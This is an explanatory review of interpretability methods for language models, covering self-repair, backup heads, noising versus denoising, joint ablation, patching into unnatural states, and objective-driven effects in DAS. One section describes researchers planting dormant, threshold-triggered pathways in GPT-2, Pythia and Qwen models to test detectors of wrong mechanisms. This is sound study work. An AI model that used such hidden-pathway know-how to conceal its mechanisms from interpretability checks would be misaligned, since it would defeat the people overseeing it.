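In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on general text in several model families, because ablating an entire layer is drastic and facts are a narrow topic. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

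Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very noisy. Self-repair for the same head could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on another, in which case the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably doesn't have a single explanation.

One of the mechanisms they found is surprisingly mundane. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, and no other component reacts,

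Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for the removal. If S/S′ were 1.05, removing the head would *raise* the logit by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda saw this happen with zero ablation, which tends to change the size of the stream the most.

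They estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure rough. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounts for no more than 4.5% of the compensation they checked. These results don't contradict each other, because the percentages have different denominators and come from different interventions. In both studies, other mechanisms account for most of the compensation.

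In the other mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe, a few neurons partly cancel an earlier component's output. In their illustration, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one that depends on it adds −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Someone who looks only at the later component sees its contribution rise from −0.7x to zero and may think it compensated for the ablation.

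Ahmad and colleagues argue that in most self-repair, the later component always responds in proportion to the earlier one, and the ablation only reveals this response. To test this, they applied a range of doses instead of a single ablation. A proportional response should follow a straight line as the dose increases, whereas the response of a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise.

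They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 directions downstream of the main components, 68 had a reliable slope. Of those 68, 52 opposed the earlier signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

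This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is already present before any ablation. It supports a general explanation less well, because most of it comes from one task and one answer position, and the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Three of the ten IOI heads also did not follow the rule.

Components often oppose each other even when nobody ablates anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was around −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The pattern was missing in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI backups.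 But it means that a direct effect is no more reliable than an ablation as a measure of importance, because the next layer may remove part of what a component wrote.

Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance to researchers looking for circuits, who mostly need to know whether a component matters, not exactly how much. A few components usually matter far more than the rest. If one head is a hundred times as important as another, repair that hides 70% of the first head's effect won't change their order. This argument fails for borderline components and for narrow tasks on which repair may be complete.

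### When either of two heads is enough

If two heads can each produce the right answer alone, removing either one does not change the answer, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time will dismiss both. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this with a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, but it would be strange to say that neither rock broke it.

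If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her rock preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption because the main heads' activity prevents the backups from contributing. Preemption is easier to discover than true overdetermination, where both causes act at once. A researcher who has found the main head can remove it and look for whatever takes over, but with overdetermination there is no obvious place to start. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, their contributions usually add up, and each has a measurable effect.

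Noising each head (patching its output from the corrupted run into the original run) and denoising it (the reverse) can distinguish these arrangements. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, and that the original run scores 1 and the corrupted run scores 0.

| How the two heads combine | Loss from noising one head | Gain from denoising one head | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
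| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column comes from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term. The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. For the OR pair, the noising effect is zero because the interaction exactly cancels the head's denoising effect. The paper also found that the backup heads in the IOI circuit had low noising effects because of negative interactions.

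Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that most automatic methods for finding circuits can miss parts of OR arrangements because they use noising. The faithfulness score doesn't reveal the omission, because a circuit needs only one branch of each OR to reproduce the model's output. Chen and colleagues combine noising with denoising, which adds little computation, and classify connections by which of the two detects them. In their experiments, OR arrangements typically linked backup routes for the same function, and AND arrangements linked different functions that were both necessary.

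Denoising alone would also miss important components, though different ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it assigned almost no importance to the IOI heads that detect the repeated name, because those heads matter only when others are active too. How much the two methods disagree depends on the prompts. When the researchers made the corrupted sentence by swapping the two names, the methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. When they used three unrelated names instead, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

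Epidemiologists think about joint causes in a similar way. In the sufficient-component cause model, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976, a disease occurs when every factor in some set is present. Each such set is a sufficient cause, and its members are component causes. The brain damage of phenylketonuria, for example, requires both an inherited enzyme deficiency and phenylalanine in the diet, so removing either factor prevents it. But if a person has two complete sets of causes for a disease, the disease still occurs after removing a factor that belongs to only one of them.

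In these terms, the IOI task has at least two sufficient causes. One contains the name movers and the earlier heads that determine which name they copy. The other contains the backup heads, many of the same earlier heads, and the absence of the name movers' normal output. Ablating one head at a time will readily detect the shared earlier heads, because both causes depend on them, but it will understate the importance of heads that belong to only one.

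The model also explains why the shares of an effect attributed to different components needn't add up to 100%. If two heads are both necessary, removing either destroys the whole effect, so their shares add up to 200%. If either head is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so their shares add up to zero. Epidemiologists' estimates of the fraction of cases each risk factor accounts for needn't add up to 100% for the same reason.

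The comparison is loose because Rothman's factors are either present or absent, whereas a head can contribute to varying degrees and self-repair is usually partial. Missed causes are also easier to find in a network, at least in principle, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any combination of heads removed.

Researchers who look only at the final output can also miss causes that affect an intermediate step. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a very small language model that can continue a numbered list. A published circuit for this behaviour contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained what activated it. Using that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer, Mueller found features for particular numbers in the first layer, which fed into features for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences.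 Applying this method to every intermediate step would produce a graph too large to read, so researchers have to choose which steps to explain.

### Removing several components together

Ablating components together can reveal much of the importance that single ablations miss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

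To check that the backups were responsible for the repair, the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs so they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This test is more informative than observing that the backups became more active, because it shows that their change in activity preserved the answer.

Testing every combination of heads is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. There are more than 9 quadrillion sets of 11, the number of name movers and backups combined, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. A researcher would have to test each set on many prompts, and current models have far more heads.

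Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a set of components that the researcher already considers important. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with that set intact and then with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes a few runs per head for each prompt. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started from the wrong three heads, chosen to do similar damage when removed, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads were removed and not only on the damage to the model.

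The results are weaker outside this well-known circuit. The ranking agreed with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method may help researchers choose which heads to examine next, but it is too weak to determine which heads are backups on a new task.

Removing more components can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads with activations from corrupted prompts, the logit difference fell by less than when they replaced only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. A large drop from a joint ablation may therefore depend partly on which components the researcher left in place.

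Gong and colleagues' method also needs a correct starting set, which a researcher will not have if two heads are fully redundant and removing either one alone has no effect. Denoising can supply this set, because restoring either head in a corrupted run should bring back the answer. The researcher can then remove the heads found this way together and see whether the original behaviour fails.

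## Interventions that put a network in states it never normally reaches

Restoring one head in a corrupted run, or removing several heads at once, creates a combination of activations that perhaps no sentence would produce. This combination may trigger behavior that ordinary text never triggers, in which case the output may be no evidence of how the network usually works.

This violates positivity, because no ordinary input gives the component the value the researcher sets while the rest of the network is in the same state. The value alone may be ordinary. If a researcher patches a head from the Alice and Bob sentence into the Mary and John sentence, the head's new value does occur on real text, but perhaps only when the rest of the network is processing Alice and Bob.

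Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that if researchers patch individual coordinates often enough, they will almost unavoidably create combinations of values that the network never normally produces. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. One input's activation is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the first input and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Patching is certain to stay within the set of natural activations only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. This is a geometric version of the positivity condition in causal inference, and a convex set satisfies it only if the set is a box with sides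 parallel to the axes.

### A patch that works through a dormant unit

Putting a network in a state it never normally reaches sometimes matters, as it does in a tiny network built by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The network multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1), so its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x). It then applies the weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is twice the second unit plus the third, or 2·0 + x = x.

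Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could change the output but is always zero.

We can patch from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1 along the sum of the first two units. This sets the sum to its value in the run on 5 by changing both units equally. The sum rises from 1 to 5, so each unit gains 2. The patched activation is h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where h and h′ are the activations on the inputs 1 and 5 respectively, and v = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

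| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch changes the output exactly as if the input had been 5, and patching from an input of −1 would flip the output's sign. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the sum of the first two units carries the input, although neither unit normally contributes to this effect. The patch takes the difference between the runs in the first unit and writes half of it into the second unit, which then holds 2, even though it is normally zero for every input.

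### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, using the IOI task and the MLP block in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. This block sits between the heads that signal which name position to avoid and the name movers that use the signal. Wang and colleagues had found that the block contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

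They used DAS to train one direction in this block and another in the residual stream just after it, so that patching along either would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They tested both directions on names and a sentence template not used in training. The table gives the average share of the original logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit.

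| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that can't influence the output, like the first unit of the toy network. Patching the whole block slightly *increased* the model's preference for the right name. The residual stream gave similar results on all three tests, which is what one would expect of a direction that the model really uses. (Some later component reads every direction in the stream, so here the "ineffective part" is only the part that the three name movers ignore.)

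As a further check, the researchers replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones of similar scale. They trained a direction on the random block's activations and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This removed more of the logit difference than the original direction had. The random block had learned nothing, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the real block had learned to represent name position.

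Makelov and colleagues saw the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction in an MLP block could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but removing the direction's ineffective part eliminated the effect, and patching the whole block did almost nothing. They also showed that such patches are nearly equivalent to rank-one edits, which make a small permanent change to a block's output weights. Hase and colleagues had found that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A dormant pathway would explain why, since an edit could create a new route to the answer in whichever layer it is made.

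They expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. The block's neurons will usually vary with the signal passing through the residual stream, and its output weights can write in the direction that later components read, which is enough to make a patch misleading. They therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where all the information at a position must pass, and checking more than the final output.

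### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that the effect will be common but reject the word "illusion". They regard the effect as a fact about the geometry of activations that methods like DAS ought to discover.

They first apply the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which both sides agree carries the input. The direction (0, 0, 1) also has an ineffective part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject this direction.

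However, this result depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. A patch uses its direction twice, first to measure the difference between the runs and then to add that difference, so a shortened direction gives a weaker patch. If the remainder is rescaled to unit length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. A footnote in the reply predicts that rescaling would make the gap larger, but rescaling removes it.

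Rescaling doesn't fix the test in the toy network, because the misleading direction then passes too. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so removing the ineffective part of either direction leaves only its component along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, both directions fail, with outputs of 1.8 for the third unit and 2.6 for the sum of the first two. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block's output depends on 768 dimensions instead of one, but it still gives reason for suspicion rather than proof.

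The reply also notes that the toy network has more than one correct description. In rotated coordinates it computes x − x + x, and the sum of the first two units carries one of the copies. Makelov and colleagues had conceded this for the toy network, but they consider it unlikely that in GPT-2 every MLP block between two communicating components contains strong signals that happen to cancel out. They also argue that a rotation that made the misleading direction look natural would have to mix the activations of components that seem to do different jobs.

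Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the size of the effect. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Their own replication gave similar figures, 4% and 70%, and they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They object that a measure based on logits can register a large effect when no answer changes. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several heads normally carry this signal together, so one component that removes almost half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

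The reply also criticises the experiment on facts, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset.

Much of this dispute is about which claim a patch is supposed to support. Patching the MLP direction can influence GPT-2's output, and a researcher who only wants to control the model may not care whether the model normally uses that direction. But the patch is poor evidence that the model stores name position in that block, and the experiment with random weights is the best reason to think so.

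### When leaving the natural range matters

An intervention can activate a dormant pathway only if it pushes activations outside their natural range, and Grant and colleagues found that common methods often do this. They tested three methods on language models from the Llama family: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and a variant of DAS. For each method, they measured the average distance the altered activations would have to move to match the natural distribution. In every case, this was larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations.

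They call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that the claim is about. For example, an intervention may move the activation in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, or change the size of a signal when later layers respond only to its sign. They call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. The same divergence can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another.

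One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Four activations (a, b, c, d) feed three units:

- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 = b − 0.5
- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

Any unit that would be negative outputs zero instead. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is positive and to class B otherwise. To turn class B inputs into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

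| Input | Activations | Units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, first, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

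Both alterations succeed, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. The second produces exactly the same unit values as a natural class A input. Both altered activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so the units one layer later can show which alteration worked through the wrong mechanism, but this distance can't.

Grant and colleagues also warn of side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network still assigns an altered input to class A until an unrelated context signal rises above 0.75, then switches to a third class. The same signal wouldn't cause that switch in the intact network. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

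As a partial remedy, researchers added a penalty to DAS training that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the same intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. But the penalty reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and the researchers had no general method for telling them apart.

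### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

Checking a detector of wrong mechanisms requires knowing which interventions used a wrong mechanism. To meet this requirement, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

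Each planted unit responds to one direction in the activations, but only above a threshold set slightly higher than the largest value on any of the test prompts. The pathways therefore stay silent and leave the model's answers unchanged until an intervention pushes the activations past the threshold. The researchers planted four kinds:

- new units that are normally silent
- extra input to one existing neuron
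- extra input spread over 64 existing neurons
- extra input spread over 128 existing neurons, with each held within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual

They then ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream across 928 configurations, using whole patches, average differences at various strengths and several forms of DAS. An intervention counted as a success if the model gave the intended answer. To find out whether a success came from the wrong mechanism, they switched the planted pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back.

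They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to a natural activation than genuine ones were.

Liu and Chen suggest that a sensitive hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas genuine successes often need a larger change. This would be a form of selection bias. An intervention can succeed through a large change or a hidden pathway, so among successes, those that use a hidden pathway will tend to involve smaller changes. Distance did better when the researchers included failed interventions, which fits this explanation. But researchers usually want to interpret only the interventions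 that worked.

### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen propose a test that examines later layers instead. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts, separately for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. After an intervention, it runs the model again while forcing every later neuron into its range for the answer that the model gave. The score is the part of the model's preference for that answer that disappears, divided by the model's typical preference on ordinary prompts:

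Score = max(0, preference before clamping − preference after clamping) / typical preference

Suppose an intervention makes the model prefer "are" by 4 logits, clamping activity to its normal range reduces this to 1, and the typical preference is 3. The score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, which means that activity outside the normal range added as much preference as the model typically has. If an intervention changes only directions that don't affect later layers, the score is zero.

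For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons out of range, the test ranked wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones with probability 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. This result is less impressive for the new silent units, because the researchers defined a wrong mechanism by switching the pathway off, and clamping these units to zero does nearly the same thing. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check.

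The fourth kind is harder because no single neuron looks unusual. The score for this kind fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Adjusting the later activations before clamping them, so that they resembled patterns from similar natural runs, raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. The score stayed close to chance on the pronoun task in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

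Individual results were also unstable. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the test's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Small numerical differences had led training to find different directions. The averages over many configurations are more reliable.

Trained interventions often used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of DAS's successes used them when the pathways could push individual neurons out of range. DAS mostly did not use them on the verb task in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was stronger. On GPT-2's pronoun task, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that used the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help when the researchers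 barred DAS from the directions that the model normally uses. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes on the pronoun task still used the pathways.

### How common the problem is in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a detector can find but not how often such pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen applied the downstream test to four unmodified models, adding the IOI task for three of them. They measured the share of successes that scored above 1. For whole patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, that share was at most 0.8% on any task in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

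They also ran a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction found by ordinary DAS or the directions in which natural activations vary most. If the model's own signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from something else. With one main direction of variation excluded, restricted DAS succeeded on 24–33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The model's own signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

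In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes (32%) on the verb task scored above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 (30%) did with four excluded. These nearly identical results should probably count as one finding. All of the high scores came from interventions on the final token at one layer. With ordinary DAS, only 2 of 808 successes there scored above 1. The high scores involved normally active neurons that the intervention had driven outside their normal range.

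Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which would distort the score. The 30% is also a share of only the 6% of examples on which restricted DAS worked in this setting. This is a good reason to distrust restricted searches in Qwen, but the 30% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary patching goes wrong.

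The low figures for ordinary methods should be read with similar caution. As a positive control, the researchers applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways. The threshold flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was unusual. Even if every success in the unmodified Pythia models had relied on unusual combinations, the test might have flagged fewer than 3% of them. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions.

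All these interventions were on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer misleading directions than inside MLP blocks. The 0.8% is therefore somewhat reassuring about ordinary patches to the stream on three simple tasks, but it provides very little reassurance about directions that a researcher trains inside an MLP block.

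## Effects created by fitting the intervention to the desired result

A trained direction can mislead researchers even if patching it never activates a dormant pathway. DAS adjusts the direction until patching produces the expected answer, so a successful patch partly measures how well the training worked. The same is true of a circuit whose components researchers select by training, because the training keeps whichever components give the right answer when the others are ablated.

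Epidemiology has only a loose counterpart, which is choosing the definition of an exposure by the result it gives. Suppose researchers who suspect that coffee causes insomnia try minimums of two, three, four and five cups a day for "heavy drinkers", then report only the cut-off that gives the largest difference. Their estimate will probably be too high, but mostly by chance, so it would tend to shrink if they used the same cut-off on new people. A direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 adjustable numbers instead of one cut-off. Patching it also has a real effect on the output, so the effect may be just as large on new prompts.

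### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Patching a trained direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation that contains it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let w be the gradient, the rise in the score per unit increase in each number of the activation. To first order (treating the score as a straight-line function of the activation), patching the whole activation changes the score by w·Δ, while patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ).

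If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w·Δ. One direction's effect can exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others moves the score the opposite way. For example, if an activation has two numbers, with w = (3, −1) and Δ = (1, 2), the first contributes 3 and the second contributes −2, for a total of 1.

| What the researcher patches | Effect on the score |
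|---|---|
| Both numbers | 3×1 + (−1)×2 = 1 |
| First number only | 3×1 = 3 |
| Second number only | (−1)×2 = −2 |
| The direction (0.92, 0.38) | 4.04 |
| The direction perpendicular to it | −3.04 |

A researcher who patches the first number and reports an effect of 3 is right about that patch. But when the network processes the second input, both numbers change and the score rises by only 1.

The direction in the fourth row lies halfway between w and Δ and has the largest effect of any single direction, ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). Patching along it raises the first number by 1.56, although the two inputs differ by only 1 in that number. Part of the effect therefore comes from a change that switching the inputs would never make. An objective that always rewards a larger effect will select this direction, whether or not it matches the researcher's intended concept. The usual DAS objective, cross-entropy,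 comes close to being such an objective because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the wanted answer.

### How much of the effect comes from the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this on the final-layer activation at the last token position. The output depends on the input only through this activation, so patching all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Any larger effect must come from the choice of direction.

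Single directions were trained with DAS in 14 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that included grammar, sentiment, facts and IOI. When the training objective was cross-entropy, the directions had a larger effect than replacing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. A second round of training started from the same initial directions and changed only the objective, which was now to match the effect of replacing the input on each pair. The resulting effects differed from that target by a median of 3.0%.

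The maximum possible excess can be predicted before any training. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output depends on was 79.7°, compared with about 82° in the two-number example. At 79.7°, the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole effect. But on IOI with twenty names, no single direction produced more than the whole effect in any model, while DAS did so in every model when it could use 16 or more directions.

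Other properties carried by the whole activation, which might favour the original answer, do not seem to explain its smaller effect. In CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), the prompt pairs for number agreement change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that changed only the number, and the excess was about the same. The excess appeared in all 84 combinations of model and task.

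Testing on new examples often doesn't remove the excess either. On IOI templates not used in training, the effect found with DAS still exceeded the effect of the whole in all 13 cases with two names. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction, so a harder test set helps, but a routine split into training and test data may not.

Earlier in the network, most positions carry only part of the information that determines the answer, so researchers have to measure the effect of patching the whole activation there. Across six small models, patching the direction found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified a film review containing the word "cherished". Patching the whole activation at that word in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing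 the input, while patching the DAS direction had 86%.

Much of this excess came from changes in attention. Patching part of an activation can make later heads attend more to the patched position, even when patching the whole activation would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention patterns at their original values, DAS lost 58% of its total excess, while whole-activation patching kept 90% of its total effect. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

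Changing the objective worked here too. When the direction was trained to match the effect of patching the whole activation at the same location, its effect ended up close to that target. This is good evidence that the objective determines the size of a learned effect. But training this way doesn't identify the right direction, because many directions can have the same effect, and a direction trained to match a number will usually match it.

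### The CausalGym ranking and a reporting check

CausalGym ranked seven methods for locating a property by how strongly their interventions change the output, and DAS came first. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided each published score by CausalGym's score for patching the whole activation. For DAS, the median ratio was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of nine model sizes. DAS scored higher than whole-activation patching in 251 of 261 entries, compared with 112 of 1,740 for the other six methods.

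They also found that the released code swapped two sets of token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting this raised some of the other methods to about the level of whole-activation patching, but DAS remained well above it. When they reconstructed the benchmark in six models, almost all of DAS's lead consisted of effects beyond what whole-activation patching produced at the same locations. DAS may still have found the right locations. For example, Arora and colleagues had traced how information about negation moves from word to word in Pythia-1B, and that account still held. But DAS also produced a large effect at the negative word itself in layers where patching the whole activation there did almost nothing.

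Arora and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They suggested that DAS gets high scores partly because its training uses the model's outputs, and they subtracted its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. After that adjustment, DAS did better than whole-activation patching on the median task only in the two smallest models.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check with three steps:

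1. Measure the effect of patching the whole activation at the same location, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and give its uncertainty.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that effect, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If only the learned direction has an effect, don't treat it as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per test pair, so compute is a poor reason to skip it.

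The check measures the size of an effect, so a misleading direction can pass it. In the toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. In GPT-2, their MLP direction would fail the check, but so would the residual stream direction that they considered faithful. A ratio above 1 therefore means that the learned effect is larger than the network's own effect at that location, but the direction isn't necessarily wrong.

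### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS in its usual form can only rotate the activations before patching one or more of the new coordinates. Researchers who suspect that a network stores information in a way that a rotation cannot isolate may use a more flexible function instead, called an alignment map. They apply the map, patch some of the coordinates it produces, then apply the inverse map. The score is the share of patches after which the network's answer matches the hypothesised algorithm's.

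Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.
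- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable in practice. They show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

Suppose the map sends the activation for sentence A to the point (1, 1) and the activation for sentence B to (2, 2). Patching the first coordinate from B into A gives (2, 1), which belongs to neither sentence. The inverse map can send this point to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. If every sentence has its own value on each coordinate, the map can assign a result to each patch separately, like a lookup table. A rotation can't do this, because the destination of each point can't be set independently.

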